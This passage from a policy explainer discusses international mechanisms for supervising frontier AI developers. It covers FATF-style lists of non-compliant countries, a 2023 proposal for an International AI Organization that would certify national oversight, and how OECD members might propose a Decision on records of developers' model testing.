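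A similar list for AI could name countries that fail to supervise their frontier developers. It would work best if customers, cloud companies or chip suppliers responded to it, as banks do to the FATF's lists. It would probably be much less effective against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. A small economy needs its links to foreign banks, but few countries could threaten to do without American or Chinese AI.

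### Who has proposed binding powers for AI?

Robert Trager and colleagues used the FATF as one of their models in a 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries' oversight of AI rather than individual companies or models. Participating countries would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The plan combines peer review with a commercial penalty, much as a stronger OECD scheme might, but it calls for a new organisation.

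Altman and his co-authors would not give the job to the OECD either, nor would Harris and Deb. They propose inspections or licences, which go well beyond accepting another country's test data. An OECD scheme limited to mutual acceptance would be easier to agree on, but it would not stop a government from allowing a dangerous model.

Finland, Norway and others recently called for compulsory risk assessments, which could give the OECD a starting point. As OECD members, the two countries could propose a Decision covering part of what they called for, beginning with records of how developers test their models. The United States could block the Decision or abstain. If it abstained, the other members could go ahead without creating any obligation for American developers.
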